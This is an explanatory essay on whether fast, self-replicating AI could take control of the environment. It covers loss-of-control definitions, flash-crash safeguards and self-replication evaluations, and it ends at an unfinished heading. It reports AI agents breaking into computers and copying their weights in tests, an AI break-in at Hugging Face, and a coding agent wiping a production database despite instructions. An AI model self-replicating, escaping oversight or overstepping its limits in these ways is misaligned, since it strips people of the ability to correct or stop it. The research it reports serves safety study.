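# Loss of Human Control over the Environment through Fast and Self-Replicating AI

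## The argument and its terms

Some people who warn about artificial intelligence argue that humans could lose control of the environment to AI systems. These systems would act far faster than people, copy themselves from one computer to another, and eventually build and power their own hardware. They would then reshape the planet to suit machines, which do not need breathable air, farmland or mild temperatures. Humans would be unable to stop the change and might not survive it.

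Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and now funds work on the dangers of AI, has put forward versions of this argument since 2012. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth* (2022) also treats the danger from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as fundamentally "an environmental risk", because the reasons to think such a system could end humanity are also reasons to think it could destroy the rest of the biosphere. Part of the argument is that risk is probability multiplied by consequences, so even a small chance of total destruction is a very large risk. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to any catastrophe that someone can describe, including far-fetched ones, so whether this one deserves attention depends on the steps that lead to it.

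### Terms

In the argument, "environment" refers to both the physical environment of air, water, land and climate, and the technical environment of networks, power grids, factories, markets and other built systems on which people depend. Control over either one means people's ability to notice a change in it, decide on a response and carry it out in time to matter. This does not require the power to prevent every change. Nobody can stop a hurricane, but forecasters can see one coming and a city can evacuate its coast before it lands. The city loses control if the warning comes too late, officials cannot agree what to do, or the evacuation routes are already flooded.

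Loss of control is a narrower idea that concerns only AI. It means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop what AI systems do, and it comes in degrees. People can lose control of an AI system without losing control of their environment. For example, a runaway program on an isolated server leaves its surroundings unchanged. People can also lose control of their environment while every machine follows its instructions, if they hand over decisions to systems that work too quickly for anyone to check. Tallinn similarly describes adopting AI as delegating decisions that humans are too slow to make, in *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded.

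An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which carries out many steps without a person approving each one. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, so an AI system that moved or multiplied would have to take its weights with it. Self-replication, for software, means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Physical self-replication means that machines build more machines of their own kind. Evidence that AI can copy a file is not evidence that it can reproduce a chip factory, which is far harder.

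### Degrees of loss of control

Officials and researchers apply the phrase "loss of control" to very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, compared definitions of the term. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks that arise when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one real case, a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition, but not under the report's, because people easily regained control of the system.

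To bring some order to this, the Apollo researchers reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed each one on two scales. Severity is how many people a scenario harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the resulting picture they drew three degrees, with boundaries that they describe as inexact:

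- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which is the figure (adjusted for inflation) at which the US government in 2011 began to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult to contain but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: harm of the greatest severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

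The argument about the environment requires the strict degree of loss of control, at least in persistence. If people can eventually contain the machines and repair the damage, they have lost control only temporarily. The required severity is less clear. Most people who make the argument would count a future in which humans survive but never again have a say over their surroundings. That future does not fit the scheme well, because it is not bounded if nobody can contain it, yet humanity is not extinct. Stix and colleagues put the gradual disempowerment of humanity outside the scope of their work.

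They also used a single estimate of economic damage for both scales, so their graph cannot distinguish a brief, enormous harm from a slow, permanent one, and much environmental change is slow and permanent. Their verbal definition of persistence is better because it includes both the difficulty of preventing the AI system from doing further harm and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already started. For example, an altered atmosphere could continue to harm people after someone had switched off every machine responsible.

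The 12 scenarios are sorted into seven types of outcome, none of them environmental. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the sorting is by final outcome, and four of the scenarios end in human extinction, however it comes about.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also doubts that there is a sharp line. Gardels reported Russell's view in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (2026) that the possibilities range from cyberattacks on infrastructure to extinction. The headline refers to a break-in by an OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gardels mentions no damage close to $1.4 billion, so the episode is a deviation on Apollo's scale.

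### Five premises

The people who make this argument seldom set it out step by step. The five premises below reconstruct it from what Tallinn and others have said at different times, and none of these people has put it in quite this form.

1. Speed: AI systems act much faster than people can respond.
2. Self-replication: they can copy themselves and persist without permission.
3. Self-sufficiency: they can maintain and extend their infrastructure without people.
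4. Changed environment: their activity changes the environment in ways that people cannot reverse or survive.
5. Motive: goals, selection or competition push them to do this, and people do not stop it.

The last of these, "motive", is a loose term and does not require malice. An AI system might pursue a goal that happens to require a great deal of land and energy. Or there may be no such goal, and the systems that spread most readily come to outnumber the rest. Competition between companies or states could have the same effect even if the AI systems were perfectly obedient.

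The full conclusion, that people permanently lose the physical environment to machines against their will, needs all five premises. If the systems are not fast, people have time to notice what is happening and intervene. If the systems cannot copy themselves, people can shut down the data centre where they run. If they cannot keep their own infrastructure running, they stop soon after the staff of the power stations stop coming to work. If they do not change the environment, people share the planet with machines they cannot command, which is unwelcome but survivable. If they have no motive, they do not use the powers they have.

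Weaker conclusions need less:

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| A disrupted internet, which people later restore | Speed, self-replication, motive |
| AI systems that nobody can shut down, in a world where people can still live | Self-replication, self-sufficiency, motive |
| A single irreversible act on the environment, through machinery that people run | Speed, changed environment, motive |
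| Permanent loss of the physical environment to machines, against people's will | All five |

A program that spreads across the internet faster than administrators can remove it does not need its own power stations, because it runs on electricity and hardware that people supply. People can therefore end the outbreak by cutting the power or replacing the machines, though this might be very expensive. This is a bounded loss of control. Even strong evidence for it does not support the claim in the last row of the table, and much confusion in public discussion comes from treating the two as one claim.

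The premises about speed and motive are the easiest to replace. A slow takeover could succeed if people consented to each stage or failed to agree to resist. As for motive, Stix and colleagues allow for "pure malfunctions", failures that have nothing to do with an AI system's goals, and expect some to occur even if developers learn to give AI the right goals. A malfunction could plausibly cause one disastrous act, but it is much harder to see how one could sustain decades of building.

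### How Tallinn's argument developed

Tallinn gave his first well-documented statement of the argument on 1 February 2012, in a lecture at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, for the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). The abstract, in CSaP's *The intelligence stairway* (2012), describes a sequence of processes that Tallinn calls the intelligence stairway. Each process produces something better than itself at shaping the future. Evolution began about four billion years ago, when physical systems that could copy themselves appeared. It produced humans, whose technology then largely replaced evolution as the main force shaping the future. Humans may produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could design its own successors and take over that role.

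The abstract has nothing about ecology. That part comes from people who reported on the lecture. In *The Intelligence Stairway*, a report dated six days after the lecture, Loveless (2012) wrote that once machines control the Earth's future, "ecological catastrophe is almost inevitable". The wording is Loveless's summary, not a transcript. The technology writer John Naughton, who was in the audience, recalled in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?* that Tallinn expected "environmental catastrophe" to result, by reasoning that Naughton could not follow. There is therefore little doubt that Tallinn made the connection, but it is less clear how strongly he put it. Tallinn (2012), *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, the abstract for a version of the talk he gave in Vancouver two weeks later, states only that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which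 AI improves AI, "may" show itself as a sudden global ecological event. It then discusses two ways of avoiding "the catastrophe", which are making AI friendly to people and confining it to narrow tasks.

Naughton's difficulty was fair, because a system could control the future without wrecking the biosphere. Tallinn supplied the missing step in 2018. He said that humans can live only within a narrow range of conditions, and that a change of a hundred degrees, which is tiny by astronomical standards, would kill everyone within minutes. An AI system would have no reason to keep conditions within that range. He also acknowledged that this framing has a tactical advantage, because countries that disagree about human rights can still agree about protecting the environment. He therefore chose the word "environmental" partly to persuade, though that does not make the claim false.

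Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy, who also heard the Cambridge lecture, raised two objections that still hold up well. The first was that a sufficiently advanced AI would look for richer resources than the Earth's, such as those on the gas giants, and would be in no hurry. This objection concerns the AI's motives, and it is weakened by the fact that a machine bound for Jupiter would still have to build its first factories and launch sites on Earth. The second was that ordinary insecure computers are the more urgent danger. A successor to Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, might set off some physical system by mistake and end life on Earth without any advanced AI. Madhavapeddy did not name such a system, but his objection shows that there is a shorter route to disaster and that securing physical machinery is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AGI.

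Over the following years Tallinn added other premises, though never all of them together. In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), he said that Facebook's news feed was already altering its users' behaviour, and worried that AI in corporate data centres would control ever more of people's "physical environment". He also thought that a system need not be fully general to threaten humanity. In the 2021 podcast from the Future of Life Institute he emphasised speed, estimating that humans run between a million and a billion times slower than AI would. He turned to self-replication in 2024, in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. There he said the most plausible early warning would be an AI system hacking its way out of the data centre that trains it, and that people could only hope the break-out would stay within computer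 networks. His priorities at the time included global off switches and limits on how fast AI may run.

Tallinn's most recent statement is Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an interview Hsu recorded with him in late April 2026. In it, he says he now fears "self-sustaining AI" above all, meaning AI that can build its own infrastructure and improve itself with no help from people. He adds that humans might be too slow for it. A listing for his 2012 lecture in Sydney, Concrete Playground's *Intelligence Stairway*, already described technology becoming "self-sustaining" and no longer requiring human input.

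Hsu raised the usual objection with Tallinn, that people can always switch the machines off. Tallinn answered that people tried to pull the plug on COVID, and the virus is still spreading. The comparison is apt in one respect, because nothing that reproduces unaided has a single off switch. But the virus lives in human hosts, whom nobody would kill to stop it, whereas AI runs on chips and electricity that people provide. Tallinn accepts this, and told Hsu that people can still pull the plug because AI cannot yet develop and maintain its own infrastructure. The comparison therefore describes what would follow if machines became self-sufficient, but gives no reason to think that they will. Tallinn's reason is economic pressure, since companies gain by removing slow and costly humans from one task after another.

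When Hsu asked for a concrete scenario of escape, Tallinn was reluctant because almost any added detail makes a scenario less likely. Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, have only about an 11 per cent chance of all being true. Yet many different scenarios might lead to the same outcome, so the outcome can be likely even when each scenario is unlikely. Tallinn's reluctance is therefore reasonable, but it is hard for critics to assess a danger when no mechanism is described. He then sketched one path, in which the economy gradually shifts from serving people to serving AI, and immediately said that it was probably not very likely because it had too many steps. The same rule applies to the five premises, which together cannot be more probable than the least probable of them.

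Tallinn does not discuss geoengineering, the intentional alteration of the climate, in the 2019 Palladium interview or in either Manifold interview. His stated worry is about machines that do not need the conditions people need, and a machine could destroy those conditions without trying to alter the climate.

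## What happens when machines act faster than people can respond

Tallinn's estimate of at least a millionfold speed gap is an extreme version of the first premise. He gave it in the Future of Life Institute podcast while arguing that brain implants would not let people keep up with AI. An implant lets a person and a machine exchange more information, but the person still thinks slowly.

Whether the estimate is right depends on what one measures, because "speed" can mean three things:

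- Thinking speed: how fast a single system works through a problem.
- Parallel output: how much many copies get done at the same time.
- Speed of change: how fast anything outside the computer becomes different.

### Thinking speed and parallel output

The term "speed superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works far more quickly. Bostrom distinguished it from collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates the difference with an internet search for one fact. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, although they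 could look up ten different facts in the same time.

Bostrom also estimated that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. Readers of the AI researcher Andrew Critch's post *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* worked out that such a figure probably comes from dividing a processor's clock speed, about a billion ticks a second, by a neuron's maximum firing rate, about a hundred times a second. But this compares parts rather than whole systems. A large AI model needs an enormous number of processor ticks to produce one word, while a person can recognise a face in the time a neuron takes to fire a few dozen times.

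The speed at which models write is a better guide. They write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Commercial services commonly deliver between 50 and 200 tokens a second, and some models exceed 1,000 on specialised chips. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or four a second. A model therefore writes roughly 10 to 40 times faster than a person can read, and nearly 200 times faster on the fastest hardware, which is a large lead but far short of a million times.

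The gap between human and machine speed is wider for decisions than for simple reactions. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but needs minutes to make sense of an unfamiliar alarm, and a group may need days to agree on what to do about it. In the 15 minutes it takes someone to read a 3,600-word account of an incident, a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce 67,500 words, about the length of a short novel, and a thousand copies could produce a thousand times as much. AI systems are therefore likely to produce more than people can check well before any single system thinks a million times faster than a person.

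Critch illustrates the speed gap between humans and AI with a film of people standing around as a train stops, slowed until they look almost like a photograph. Humans would look like this to a fast AI, much as plants look to humans. Critch then asks viewers to picture AI all over the world making "decisions and actions 10 million times faster than us" for a year, which would be ten million years for the AI. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film, and those who saw it spent much longer thinking of ways that things could go wrong. This is evidence that the film is persuasive, but it does not show that the film is accurate. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the film runs about 26 times slower than life. That happens to be roughly how far a present-day model outpaces a human reader, but it falls short of ten million by a factor of nearly 400,000.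 Another reader questioned the word "actions", since a system that decides ten million times faster does not necessarily move anything ten million times faster.

### Why delay destroys control

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. People can lose control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are if it finishes its task before they understand what it is doing.

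Wiener's more important point was that control requires information as well as power. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body does not signal where the limbs are. In the same way, people who have an off switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory is slow compared with a computer, but the news that nobody is buying the bottles reaches the owner even more slowly.

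A little arithmetic makes this exact. The response delay is the time between the start of a change and an effective human reaction to it. The doubling time is the time in which a growing process becomes twice as large. If a process doubles every T hours and people respond after D hours, then by the time they respond it has grown by a factor of

2^(D/T)

| Response delay (D) | Doubling time (T) | D/T | Growth before people respond |
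|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 6 hours | 8 | 256 times |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 4 | 16 times |
| 48 hours | 96 hours | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 8 years | 1 year | 8 | 256 times |

How much a process grows before people act depends on the ratio of their delay to its doubling time, rather than on its speed alone. If people take two days to act, a process that doubles every six hours reaches 256 times its original size, while one that doubles every four days grows by less than half. A process that doubles only once a year also reaches 256 times its original size if a government takes eight years to act.

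Cutting the delay by one doubling time therefore halves the size of the problem. Suppose the 48 hours consist of 24 to notice, 12 to decide and 12 to act. An alarm that cut the time to notice to one hour would reduce the growth from 256 times to about 18 times, even if people decided and acted no faster.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the doubling never slows, but real processes run out of room, fuel or money, so the formula overestimates growth over long delays. It also assumes that the response works at once, whatever the size of the problem, which is too optimistic. If a malicious program starts on one computer and doubles every six hours, after 48 hours it is on 256 computers and spreading to about 30 more an hour. A team that can clean only 20 an hour will never catch up, although it could easily have done so a day earlier. The formula also does not predict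 the doubling time, which depends on how much hardware the copies can reach in the case of an AI system, and on how long machines take to build more machines in the case of factories.

### Two failures in the stock market

For years, computers have traded shares faster than people can follow, so markets offer real cases of the problem. On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already falling, dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

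At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again, largely to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same group had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

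The futures price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price steadied, then began to rise. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, so the pause ended the fall without anyone having to find the cause or switch the program off.

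Individual shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically after a sharp fall so staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers left. Firms that went back to trading by hand could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. A few shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were normal again by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

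*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records from the futures exchange, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, found "no one culprit" and pointed to nervous markets and scarce buyers as well as the big sale. Programs that were each working as intended together produced a fall that was over before most people could have understood it.

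The trading firm Knight Capital suffered a malfunction on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this code on, and an earlier change had disconnected the counter that stopped the code when an order was complete. When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill customers' orders over and over.

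Knight Capital's faulty trading software turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute of delay. The loss grew in proportion to time rather than by doubling, but its size still depended on how long Knight took to stop the software.

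Nothing halted the orders automatically, so Knight's staff had to stop them. They first made matters worse by removing the new software, which they guessed was at fault, from the seven servers where it worked. This set off the old code there too. Staff also had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. This is almost exactly Wiener's ataxia, because the firm was able to stop the orders and had the information it needed, but nobody received that information in a form that made the need to act clear.

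Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed it in about a second. But staff had to watch for the limit themselves, on a monitoring screen that did not display it and lagged when trading was heavy. If Knight had connected the limit to its servers so that trading stopped automatically, the error would probably have done little damage.

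### Safeguards built in advance

US exchanges have had rules for halting the whole market since 1988, but none of these halts was triggered on 6 May 2010, according to regulators' staff quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. An automatic safeguard only helps if its threshold is set in the right place. Within weeks the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual large shares, and in May 2012 it approved a broader system called limit up-limit down. The Federal Register's *Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis, the National Market System Plan* (2012) describes this system, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. In the original proposal the band was 5 per cent either way for most large companies and 10 per cent for most others, and twice as wide near the opening and close of trading. The system also pauses trading to allow for genuine price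 moves beyond the band.

Regulators and exchanges needed two years to agree on this system, and it became permanent only with the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). It can act in seconds during an emergency because people have already done the slow work of deciding how large a movement is too large. *Superintelligence 5* gives the similar example of a shop, which can stop someone from stealing chewing gum as fast as any individual could because the company spent months beforehand working out where staff should stand and what they should do.

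Market-wide trading halts had their first real test under the current thresholds in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and this happened four times in ten days. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, too soon for a committee to meet and agree on a halt. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, but the group consisted of the exchanges and their industry advisers, who were assessing their own system. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but also that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most, and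 that on balance they helped.

The regulators' staffs argued in the official report on the flash crash that a pause gives people time to rethink and programs time to reset. A pause does not solve anything by itself, and five seconds is too short for a person to rethink, though it is plenty for a program. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Outside US trading hours, the CME now stops trading in S&P 500 futures for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5 per cent within an hour, according to the CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

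These successes are good evidence that people can control machines that act faster than they do, but markets are an unusually easy case. Every order has to pass through an exchange that can refuse it. Exchanges know to watch the price, they can cancel bad trades afterwards, and the trading programs do not try to get around the halt. A program spreading between private computers does not have to pass through a central point that can block it, and nobody can undo a chemical leak. A capable AI system with a reason to avoid the safeguard would be even harder to control, since it could look for a way around it that the designers had not thought of.

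### The pace of physical work

Critics object that most of the environment cannot change as fast as a stock market, because faster thinking does not speed up experiments, chemistry, construction or permits. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody could cure a disease just by thinking about existing data, because researchers have to wait for cells, animals and patients to respond to treatment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations are slow to adopt even inventions that work, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

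To illustrate the objection, suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 30 thinking and 70 waiting for concrete to set or cultures to grow. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the project would still take just over 70 days. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another seven hours. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

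Moving things faster also takes much more energy, so nobody can take over existing equipment and simply run it as fast as an AI thinks. As a reader of Critch's post pointed out, the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. A machine that repeated the same movement 100 times faster would use 10,000 times the energy on each stroke and make 100 times as many strokes, so it would need a million times the power unless it could recover energy as it slowed down.

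One reply is that an AI system could work in parallel, running a thousand week-long experiments in the same week. Another reader of Critch's post imagined a system holding thousands of conversations at once, earning money in many jobs and hiring people through front companies to do physical work. This is plausible, and it greatly weakens the claim that software without a body is harmless. But the people it hired would work at human speed, and hiring thousands of them would give others many chances to notice. Parallel work also helps little when each step depends on the result of the last. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* claimed that important discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, because science cannot absorb so much work at once. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. On either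 explanation, progress would grow more slowly than the number of minds working on it.

Simulation is another way to avoid slow physical tests. Engineers already test aircraft and computer chips in software before they build them, and a fast system could test far more designs this way. Simulation works well when people understand the physics and have measured the materials. Much of biology has not been understood or measured this well, so someone has to do the experiments first, and a simulation that is 95 per cent right may still produce a design that fails.

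Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that humanoid robots are probably too big for AI, and that much smaller ones would suit it better because they can be faster. Bostrom likewise suggested that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny. A small limb can finish a movement sooner because it has less mass to swing and less distance to cover, which is why a fly can dodge a hand. Tiny robots might therefore speed up delicate work such as assembling electronics or handling samples. They would do much less for mining, smelting and pouring foundations, because moving or heating many tonnes of material takes the same minimum energy however small the machines are.

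Unlike physical limits, permits delay only those who apply for them. An AI system acting illegally would not wait for planning permission, though construction would still take time. Legal delay also gives law-abiding companies a reason to lobby for fewer checks. If human approval is the slowest step, a firm that persuades regulators to drop it gains an advantage over firms that keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption has usually been slow, but this kind of competition can speed it up.

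Speed can also help defenders. If they use AI to watch networks and isolate infected machines, their response delay may fall from days to seconds, and the attacker's speed matters much less. For this to work, people must authorise the system in advance, because waiting for human approval during an emergency would slow it down again. Some defences will then misfire, and they may interact badly, as the trading firms' separate pauses did in 2010. People who hand over every urgent decision to keep up also lose some of the control they wanted to protect. It is much safer to delegate a narrow power to pause something for a few minutes than a general power to respond.

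### What speed alone can threaten

Speed alone poses the greatest risk to the parts of the environment that software can already change without anything having to be built first.

| Part of the environment | Time a harmful change could take | At risk from speed alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades |
| Computer networks | Minutes to days | Yes, and few single points exist where anyone can stop the spread |
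| Power grids, dams and chemical plants under computer control | Seconds to hours | Yes for damage, which may take months or years to repair |
| New mines, factories and power stations | Months to years | No |
| Land, oceans and climate | Years to decades | No, except for sudden releases from existing plants |

The times in the table are rough, but the differences between the rows are large enough that this matters little. The table also shows that breaking things is faster than building them. A command to open a valve takes effect in seconds, whereas the factory that made the valve took years to build. Kelly's objection is therefore strong against the idea that a fast AI would quickly cover the planet with its own industry, but weak against the idea that it could quickly wreck something people have already built and connected to a network. To take over land or change the climate, AI systems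 would need years of physical work, which would give people time to notice, though whether they used that time would depend on politics.

The best protection for connected machinery is often a physical device that doesn't depend on AI. A pressure-relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control software is doing, and a mechanical stop can prevent a dam's gate from opening too far. These devices don't have to detect an attack or wait for a decision, so they respond almost immediately. Even an attacker that thinks a million times faster than a person cannot override them through software.

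## What AI systems have done in self-replication tests

Since 2023, several groups have tested how close AI models are to making working copies of themselves.

### The stages of replication

An AI agent that replicates has to complete four stages:

- Gaining a machine: the agent gets permission to run programs on another computer, because someone provides it, or by renting it or breaking in.
- Moving the model: it transfers the weights and the supporting software. This includes the harness, the program that turns a model's text into actions.
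- Starting the copy: it gets the model running on the new hardware, which may differ from the old.
- Repeating the process: the copy does the same to another machine.

Computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, have completed all four stages since the 1980s without AI. A worm is usually small, but it can use only the weaknesses its author chose in advance, so it fails on machines that lack them. An AI model is far larger and needs better hardware, but it can adapt to a machine that nobody prepared it for.

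A test that gives the agent a machine does not measure whether it can get one itself. An agent that makes one copy has not shown that the copy can make another. The probabilities of completing each stage also multiply, so an agent with an 80 per cent chance at each of the four stages completes all of them only about 41 per cent of the time.

Nearly all the experiments below measure capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) rather than tendency (whether it tries), so in those experiments the researchers told the agent to replicate.

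### Early tests and the "red line"

In 2023 researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, published an early set of tests for autonomous replication and adaptation, their term for an AI acquiring resources, copying itself and coping with new obstacles. Their agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks.

By late 2024, international statements on AI safety often listed self-replication among the "red lines" that AI must not cross, and leading AI companies ranked it among the gravest risks. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models and concluded that self-replication was still far off. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had already crossed this red line. They had built agents around two open-weight models, which anyone can download, and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials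 and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. In a 2025 follow-up study, a smaller Alibaba model succeeded in 70 per cent.

The researchers gave the Fudan agents access to the machine where the copy would run, so the agents did not have to break in. Critics also said that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, that the agents could use scripts written in advance, and that the result fell short of METR's stricter standard. However, the agents recovered from errors that would have stopped a fixed program, and fairly weak models did what OpenAI and Google had thought much stronger models could not do. The Fudan team probably succeeded because they built a better harness.

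The Fudan agents crossed the red line if it means that an AI system can install itself on a machine it already controls, though a short script can do that too. The experiments came nowhere near crossing a stricter line, which would require an AI system that can spread against its owners' wishes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its test suite RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining computing power, obtaining model weights, installing copies and keeping them running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. These scores do not mean the model is close to full replication, because a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of at least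 one success in ten attempts. If it had to complete four such tasks in a row without retrying, it would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts.

AISI tested the parts of self-replication separately and did not claim that an agent able to do each one could do them all together. Models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but had more trouble installing copies of themselves on the machines they obtained and keeping access to those machines.

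### Palisade Research's test of the whole process

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the stages together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In the basic version, an agent on one computer received written instructions to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

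The researchers made the second computer easy to enter. It ran a website they had built with one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have. The agent knew the computer's address, and the site stored login details for the whole machine, which real sites rarely do.

The table gives the results for the first target. Numbers such as 122B in the Qwen names are the model's parameter count in billions. Parameters are the adjustable values that make up a model's weights.

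| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
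| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report. This is reasonable for measuring capability, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The rates for all runs better show how often models copied themselves when asked, and for some models they are much lower. GPT-5.4, for example, refused 56 per cent of the time and made a working copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs. But refusals are an unreliable safeguard, because they varied with the wording of the request and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

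The samples are small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs (33 per cent), so its true success rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 50 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B also scored 33 per cent, but the two models may not be equally capable. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is still far too large to be chance.

#### Copying someone else's weights

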